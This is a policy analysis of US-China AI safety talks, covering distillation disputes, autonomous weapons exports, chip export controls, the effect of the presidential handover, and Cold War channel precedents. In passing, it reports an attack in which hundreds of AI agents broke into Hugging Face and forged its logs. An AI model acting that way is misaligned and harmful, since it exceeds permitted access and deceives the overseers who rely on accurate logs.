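Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum accusing foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. According to Fudan University, the memorandum called for American agencies and AI companies to share more intelligence and coordinate their defences. Kratsios, the office's director, made his accusation against Moonshot AI in June. Beijing rejects such charges as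 groundless.

Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. The best evidence would be the American company's record of who asked its model what, but customers can use false names and foreign intermediaries to hide who they are. Similar answers from two models are weak evidence, because AI-written text is widespread online and ends up in every developer's training data.

Washington mostly treats distillation as theft, and Asia Times reported in July that protecting intellectual property would be near the top of the September agenda. Both governments could more easily accept a safety argument against distillation. A model distilled from Fable might pick up some of its hacking skills without Anthropic's monitoring and safeguards. If the developer then published the weights, those skills would be available to anyone.

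Beijing could discuss that risk without admitting that any Chinese company had stolen anything.

### Autonomous weapons

Both countries control arms exports, but neither has a special ban on exporting weapons that choose and attack targets without a human.

Any military AI systems the United States sells are subject to its ordinary arms export laws, which require government approval. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI covers how governments develop and use these systems but doesn't prohibit their sale.

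Under China's arms export regulations, sales should serve the buyer's legitimate self-defence and should not harm regional peace or interfere in the buyer's internal affairs. In 2020 China joined the Arms Trade Treaty, which forbids transfers that a state knows will be used for war crimes. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Since September 2023 China has restricted exports of some powerful civilian drones and prohibited exporting others for military purposes.

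These rules all apply whether or not a human approves each attack. China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing a manufacturer might sell.

Weapons exports have caused friction before. In November 2019 Mark Esper, then Trump's secretary of defence, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous and able to carry out lethal strikes. The advertisements are weak evidence of what the drones could do, but they suggest that the sellers expected no trouble from the Chinese government.

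The two governments' summaries of their AI talks do not mention the sale of such weapons. The pledge on autonomous drones that a newspaper reported before Woodside was about their use. Even on its broadest reading, what Bessent announced after Shenzhen would keep humans involved in each country's own military decisions, and either country could still sell autonomous drones to a third. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding does not appear in any written statement, so negotiators have no text to extend to exports.

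### Safety measure or containment?

The US government says its chip controls protect national security and do not belong in the AI talks. The Chinese government says the controls are meant to hold China back and damage the trust the talks depend on.

American negotiators have fairly consistently kept chips off the agenda of the AI talks. They said before Geneva that export controls were not negotiable, and Greer said the controls were not part of the AI discussions in New York. Liu says the Beijing summit left advanced chips and export controls "outside the room". In Shenzhen, according to CNA, chips came up in neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account.

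But the administration has bargained over export controls in trade talks. It suspended the Affiliates Rule after trade negotiations with China, and The Business Times describes a tacit bargain that exchanged restraint on technology controls for minerals. Bessent's position also makes the separation harder, because he leads the AI dialogue for the United States and BIS says that his department, the Treasury, directed the writing of the November rule with the National Security Council. He Lifeng is unlikely to forget the Treasury's role in export controls when he and Bessent discuss accidents.

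Whether the export controls make anyone safer depends on the danger. They probably slow the Chinese military's use of advanced AI, which was BIS's stated aim in 2022. A shortage of chips may also lead Chinese developers to release fewer powerful models that someone could misuse. The controls do almost nothing to stop a gang that has already downloaded a model. They also do nothing to prevent accidents at American companies, such as the attack on Hugging Face by American AI agents in July 2026.

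The decision to sell the H200 is hard to reconcile with the safety argument, because taking a 25 per cent share of the revenue does not reduce any danger that Chinese access to powerful chips poses to the world. Domestic politics also strongly influenced the timing of the November rule. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls, had resigned days earlier in a scandal involving a woman alleged to be a Chinese spy. China rejects the report about her. Rush Doshi, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, said the scandal had driven the rule, according to VOA.

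American rules lend some support to Beijing's charge of containment. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), a law firm's summary, says that the December 2024 rules were "aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI" and at impairing its chip industry. BIS justified this on national security grounds. The two descriptions are compatible, because American officials want to slow China down and think that doing so makes the United States safer.

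Although it has tried to contain China, the United States has also offered it a chip far better than the H20. The Chinese government has held up the purchases, so some of China's shortage is now its own choice. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times argue that the controls help Chinese companies become self-sufficient. Investors seemed to agree in part. The day after the November rule, shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6 per cent, while those of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by up to 9 per cent.

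The export controls have not prevented the governments from meeting, even if they have undermined the talks in other ways. Four weeks after BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, Xi agreed at Woodside to hold talks on AI. Two days after the November 2026 rule came out, Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump, and the next day he called for closer coordination on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Beijing sees Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls. If she is right, the controls gave Xi a reason to keep talking.

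US export controls have damaged the talks themselves. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation used part of the single day of talks to protest against them. The controls also make some practical cooperation harder, because a Chinese company that depends on rented chips abroad will hesitate to disclose how much computing power it has and where. An agreement to verify the size of training runs would require that information.

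The United States could offer China chips in return for limits on open-weight models, though MacCarthy and Schonander warn against this kind of bargain. Such a trade looks less attractive than it did in 2024. Beijing has shown that it isn't sure it wants the chips on offer, and it may restrict its best models even without a deal. Trump might also be unable to keep his side of the deal. The House of Representatives passed its own bill against remote access in January 2026, and the Democrats, some of whom accuse the Department of Commerce of being too lax, won both chambers of Congress in November.

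## Whether the change of administration damaged the talks

Congress or the next president can overturn a president's deal with Beijing. The presidency changed eight months after the Geneva meeting on AI. People who think this harmed the talks mostly make an argument about continuity.

### The argument for continuity

The argument has three premises:

1. Rival governments take years to build up shared terms, officials who know their counterparts, and a habit of warning each other.
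2. They lose these things when talks lapse.
3. They need them before a crisis, because a crisis leaves no time to build them.

If all this is true, a government that lets talks lapse makes both countries less safe, even if nothing goes wrong for years. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a report from an American think tank, Godek and Elmgren urge the two governments to set up channels "before they are needed in a crisis". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing lack "a habit of talking".

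History supports the claim that governments should set up communication channels before a crisis. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recalls that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet diplomats in Washington gave urgent messages for Moscow to a telegraph company's runner and hoped he wouldn't stop on the way to chat with a girl. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after they had come close to nuclear war.

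But the other side may not answer a hotline call. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line between the two militaries, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, describes the incident in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* and thinks an AI hotline could go unused in the same way. The incident supports the part of the argument about habit, since the equipment was in place but the Chinese military was unwilling to use it.

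The two governments can announce a channel quickly, but agreeing on what the words mean takes longer. In September 2026 the incident channel went from an American proposal to an announcement by both governments in less than a week. The single sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima took more than a year. CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), published just before the Geneva meeting, found that the two sides had made little progress in defining the talks they had promised five months earlier.

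Kimmel also warns that terms such as "secure and controllable" may in one country mean protecting users and in the other mean protecting domestic technology from foreigners, a difference that a week of negotiations would not settle.

### What survived the handover

Whether the lapse destroyed anything depends on what existed in January 2025. The table compares the talks under Biden with those of late 2026.

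| | Under Biden | By November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks of advanced AI and each side's way of managing them | Risks and benefits of AI, with a channel for incidents | Lapsed, then rebuilt on a broader basis |
| US lead agency | National Security Council and State Department | Treasury | Replaced |
| Chinese lead | Foreign ministry | Vice-premier for economic affairs, through the trade consultations | Replaced |
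| US personnel | Sullivan, Chhabra and Center | Bessent and Greer | Nobody carried over |
| Chinese personnel | Wang Yi and Yang Tao | He Lifeng and Li Chenggang | Xi and Wang still in office, but other officials run the talks |
| Commitment on nuclear weapons | The Lima statement | No joint renewal, though Washington repeated its own older promise in 2025 | Survived on paper |
| Commitment to meet | A second round "at an appropriate time" | A dialogue with a month set for its next session | Lapsed, then rebuilt |
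| Unofficial dialogue | Several groups, including Brookings with Tsinghua | Several groups, some of which helped prepare the new talks | Survived |

The officials in charge changed on both sides, although only the United States had changed its government. Beijing seems to have picked He Lifeng to match Bessent, so the talks also lost the Chinese officials who had been in Geneva because of the American handover.

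The loss from the change of administration may have been small. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* points out that the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side in 2024, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI questions. Its officials treated the dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, and others in Beijing knew more about testing models.

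Once Chhabra and Center had left, nobody on the American side had the job of keeping the talks going. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine parts of the American government that contribute to governing frontier AI, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury. None of them is clearly responsible for evaluating models, deciding whether to release one, or holding risk talks with another country. The American side had this problem before Trump won the election, and China has a similar one with a different set of agencies.

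The unofficial groups preserved some knowledge. Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, counted twelve such dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. Brookings wants its own dialogue to give officials new ideas as well as help the participants understand each other. These groups can maintain a shared vocabulary, and their former officials know whom to call, but they still need serving officials to respond.

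By January 2025, the two governments had therefore produced only one day of talks, one sentence on nuclear weapons and a few personal contacts. The stronger complaint is that they could have done more afterwards but did not.

### Twenty-eight months

The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and Bessent and He discussed AI in New York 28 months later, on 20 September 2026. Biden was president for the first eight of those months and Trump for the other twenty. The gap at the presidential level was shorter, with 18 months between the Lima statement and the presidents' agreement in Beijing to hold a dialogue.

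AI changed a great deal in that time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a capabilities index that combines models' results on many tests into one score, so that one can compare models that never took the same tests. The best score rose from 128.8 at the time of Geneva to 167 in September 2026. It had already reached about 142 in December 2024, so roughly a third of the rise came while Biden was still in office. (The scale has no natural zero, so the figures don't mean that models became 30 per cent better. They also measure ability, not danger.)

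Much of what a second round in 2024 might have settled would have been out of date by 2026, so the lapse did less damage than its length suggests. For example, officials defining an AI incident in 2024 would hardly have thought of hundreds of agents breaking into a company together and forging its logs.

The speed at which AI changes is also a reason to meet often. If delegations had met every six months after Geneva, they would have held four more rounds before New York and could have revised their terms as the technology changed. The Biden administration met less often than that, holding one round in the fourteen months between Woodside and Trump's inauguration. At that pace, there would have been about two more rounds before New York.

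The most serious known AI incident of the period, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, happened during the gap in the talks. An American company's agents attacked another American company, so Washington had no need to explain itself to Beijing. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao, of Tsinghua University, writes that an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped to contain the attack, and takes this as evidence that the two countries need each other when AI fails unexpectedly. Officials could also have usefully studied the incident together, but they had no forum for doing so at the time.

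### The case that little was lost

The opposing case is that Trump can't have broken off the Geneva dialogue because it had already stalled in the eight months before he took office. Its meetings had stopped, and the governments had not set a date for another attempt.

The two sides returned to talks because Mythos frightened them both, not because of an inherited channel. Singer wrote on the eve of the Beijing summit that 2026 was "a much better time than 2024" for such talks, because concern about extreme risks was no longer one-sided. He pointed to Shanghai AI Lab, which had developed its own tests for such risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to what his company had found.

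Chinese researchers reached conclusions close to Anthropic's during a period when the two governments were mostly not discussing AI, which is good evidence that shared understanding doesn't have to come from official talks. But researchers in Shanghai and San Francisco can agree with each other without knowing what their own governments would do in an emergency.

The governments wanted to talk in 2026 because of Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, but senior officials did not discuss AI until September. In July, according to Reuters' sources, Chinese authorities still had to decide which ministries to send. That would already have been settled if the earlier dialogue had not lapsed. The quarrels over distillation might have delayed a meeting anyway, so the lapse probably caused some weeks or months of the delay, but not all of it.

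Defenders of the new arrangement can also argue that presidents achieve more than working-level delegations. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions. In May, however, Trump told Fox News that it was hard to put on guardrails while the two countries were competing, according to Geopolitechs. He still approved the talks, and he faced less suspicion of being weak on China than a Democrat would have.

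The most important result under Biden also came from the presidents, in Lima, but their officials had prepared the wording. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi apparently had no prepared sentence on military AI, and Bessent afterwards described their understanding in three different ways. Leaders can commit their governments to more than a delegation can, but unless officials work on the text, nobody can be sure what the leaders have agreed to.

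The change of administration mainly lengthened an existing gap between talks. The American officials who knew the subject left, and their replacements at first saw little reason to discuss it with China. A Democratic president would probably have held a second round in 2025, since Beijing had agreed to one in principle and Sullivan's team was working towards it. Nothing suggests that this round would have gone much better than the first. The United States would still have refused to discuss chips, and Mythos did not yet exist.

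### What Americans expect from talking

Some former officials value the talks even if they never produce an agreement. Jeannette Chu, who worked on export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July 2026 that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She said that Americans who shut themselves out would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

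Chu thinks Washington lost information with every round of talks that didn't happen. She may overestimate how much, since Chinese officials can read her remarks too and respond by sending diplomats who say little. Americans can also learn a good deal about Chinese AI by reading published research and testing open-weight models. Talks are better suited to finding out how Beijing would react to an accident, which Americans can't learn from research or models.

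Sullivan makes a less competitive case in Arab News, writing that there is "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement", even if it is modest at first.

Chris McGuire doubts that the relationship can support much more than the results of September 2026. If he is right, the missing rounds of talks would have produced few agreements. According to VOA, he still thinks dialogue can help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

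Kimmel asked two groups to rate twelve possible subjects for official talks: seven former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China under Obama, Trump and Biden, and six people from the unofficial AI talks. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. The former officials thought meaningful progress was more likely than not on only two subjects, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly every subject.

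The samples are tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, so the exact ratings mean little. But the people with experience of official talks were more pessimistic, and one of the two subjects they thought promising was nuclear risk, which the Treasury is poorly placed to handle. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which does not mention AI, commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, so that subject may now be handled in separate talks.

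In *Xi Comes to Washington*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Harding (2026) argues that the United States should define stability as the absence of coercive Chinese behaviour and "not merely the continuation of leader-level dialogue". He would judge a summit by whether China keeps its promises. On AI, he advises American officials to be sceptical of any guardrails they can't enforce or verify.

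Everything the two governments have announced on AI, including the Lima statement, fails Harding's test. The test is reasonable for a promise of self-restraint but suits a warning channel less well, because a country that receives a warning can act on it whether or not it trusts the sender, and loses little if the warning never comes.

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the libertarian-leaning think tank R Street, supports crisis channels and discussions of military AI but says Washington should stop short of accepting enforceable limits on American companies. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of navies after the First World War, and the ban on biological weapons also began with talks. Harding, by contrast, distrusts commitments because nobody can enforce them. Under either position, the talks could produce little except information and warnings.

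### American promises and Chinese suspensions

China saw the American handover as one instance of a wider problem with policy continuity. In its account of the May 2026 summit, it called on both sides to "maintain policy continuity and stability" and to "honor our words". Harding (2026) quotes these phrases in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* and calls the demand ironic, given China's record of industrial espionage and intellectual property theft.

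Xiao describes the American signals as contradictory. Washington wants to discuss shared risks, but it also treats Chinese AI as a strategic threat and keeps adding restrictions. Xiao wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology controls just before talks. US policy has also swung within a single administration, as it did over the H20 chip.

Chen Xia, a columnist from Shandong province quoted by Asia Times (2026), predicted in the summer of 2026 that the American interest in talks would not last. Chen called it a tactical move before the congressional elections and expected containment to become more obvious afterwards. Less than two weeks after the elections, the Department of Commerce restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. The timing fits the prediction, but the scandal at Nvidia could also explain the restriction, and the AI talks went ahead anyway.

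Other Chinese experts ask for terms that would bind both sides. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants cooperation to be reciprocal, with each country sharing its incident reports and its methods for evaluating models, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The state broadcaster CCTV took a stiffer position in a post before the September talks, demanding that the United States first prove that any rules work on its own companies, according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

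Kimmel lists several occasions on which China itself broke off talks over an unrelated political crisis. After Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that it also suspended a military hotline, which the two sides agreed to restore in November 2023 but then rarely used. In July 2024, Beijing broke off the nuclear arms talks over arms sales to Taiwan.

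Kimmel also mentions the American-led bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision between a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane in 2001. Both led to sharp cuts in contacts, and after the collision the Pentagon itself kept military exchanges to a minimum for some time.

None of these interruptions resulted from a change of president. Two were about Taiwan, and two followed deadly accidents involving the armed forces. An AI dialogue could survive American elections and still end over an arms sale. A serious AI accident might also lead one government to stop talking when the channel was most useful.

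Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing an agenda, which left the United States to propose most of the subjects. If Beijing had published one, other governments and the next American administration could have held it to that agenda.

### Three older precedents

Earlier arrangements show what happens to communication channels and promises when governments change. This section discusses the hotline and the accidents agreement separately, although Washington and Moscow used them together.

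| Arrangement | Began | Changes of government | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China agreement on commercial cyber-theft | September 2015 | Obama to Trump, January 2017 | Reaffirmed in October 2017, in dispute by late 2018 |
| US-China military maritime talks | January 1998 | Five changes of US president | Still meeting in November 2026, after a long break |
| US-Soviet hotline | June 1963 | Every change of US president since, and the end of the Soviet Union | Still exists, now with Russia |
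| US-Soviet accidents agreement | September 1971 | Every change of US president since, and the end of the Soviet Union | No end date, and Russia took it over |

Obama and Xi announced the cyber agreement during Xi's visit to Washington in 2015. Each promised that his government would not steal trade secrets through hacking to give its companies an advantage. Officials from both countries then met regularly to discuss cybercrime.

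The Trump administration kept the agreement but folded the meetings into a new dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity. At the first session, in October 2017, both sides said they would abide by what Obama and Xi had agreed. The dialogue does not appear to have met again. In December 2018 the US Department of Justice charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign of theft, and American officials said that China had broken its promise.

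The agreement therefore survived the handover and failed afterwards. Kimmel blames its wording, since it banned only theft intended to help companies compete, and neither government trusted the other to judge intent. The trade war that began in 2018 also left little goodwill for settling disputes. Similarly, the Lima statement's survival under a new president does not show that it has any effect.

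The maritime talks have lasted much longer. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, officers from the two militaries meet to discuss how their ships and aircraft can operate safely near each other. The agreement did not prevent the EP-3 collision in 2001. In December 2020, a month before Biden took office, the Chinese officers did not attend a scheduled video meeting after a dispute about the agenda.

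The working group's longest recent break had nothing to do with an election. The group met in December 2021, and China suspended the talks the following August. VOV World's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety* reports that the officers met again in Honolulu in April 2024. The same American president was in office for the whole gap of about 28 months, which was as long as the gap in the AI talks.

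They could then pick up where they had stopped, because the agreement was still in force, the same military commands sent officers, and everyone knew what the meeting was for. By contrast, Bessent and He spent much of their first discussion of AI on setting up a mechanism.

The maritime talks then continued from Biden's administration into Trump's without much trouble. Global Times (2026) reports meetings in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai that November, at the same time as the summit in Shenzhen. In Shanghai the officers reviewed a year of encounters at sea and in the air under rules that both sides had accepted, and chose topics for the following year.

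The US-Soviet hotline soon outlasted the leaders who set it up. Kennedy died within months of the agreement, and Khrushchev lost power in 1964. Their successors used the line in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its neighbours, to avoid being drawn into fighting each other. According to Lawfare, leaders used it again over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Operators at both ends also exchange test messages around the clock.

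The 1971 accidents agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union added duties to the hotline. Each government promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon and start a war. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems if these could create such a risk. The following year, the two countries set up a commission where officials regularly discussed how the agreement was working. A new president inherited both the duties and the commission.

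### What helps a channel outlast a government

Permanent staff run the longest-lasting of these channels. Hotline operators and naval officers keep their posts when a president leaves, and their organisations train replacements. Bessent will probably be gone by January 2029, when the next US president is due to take office, and He Lifeng may leave earlier, since China is due to appoint a new government in March 2028. If an AI dialogue depends on the two of them, other officials will have to take it over within a few years at most for it to continue.

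Routine work helps too. The maritime officers have a year of encounters to review even when relations are good, and a cancelled meeting is conspicuous. Officials in the AI dialogue could also review recent incidents at each session. Godek and Elmgren's design, which is modelled on the maritime talks, includes routine exchanges of information and reviews after incidents. They read the precedents as showing that talks last when they are regular and narrow and both sides see some use in them.

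A written duty is harder to neglect than a statement in each government's readout. The 1971 agreement specified what officials had to report and had no end date. The US and China don't need a treaty to create such a duty, and neither seems ready for one. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* suggests a "lightweight, but formalized" mechanism, and a short memorandum between two agencies would fit that description.

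Keeping a channel narrow also protects it from wider disputes. The maritime officers don't try to settle who owns the South China Sea. But the cyber agreement involved the commercial rivalry, and each accusation of theft put the whole agreement in doubt. Beijing counts the AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations, so a tariff dispute could delay a warning about an AI agent.

None of the older cases involved mutual trust. American and Soviet leaders kept the hotline because both feared an unintended nuclear war. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says Beijing has a comparable interest, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. A change of American president doesn't alter that interest.

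Xiao proposes starting with named emergency contacts in each country's relevant agencies and gradually formalizing the arrangement as the talks progress. These contacts could be career officials, and the next administration could keep them in place without endorsing anything Trump and Xi had said about AI.
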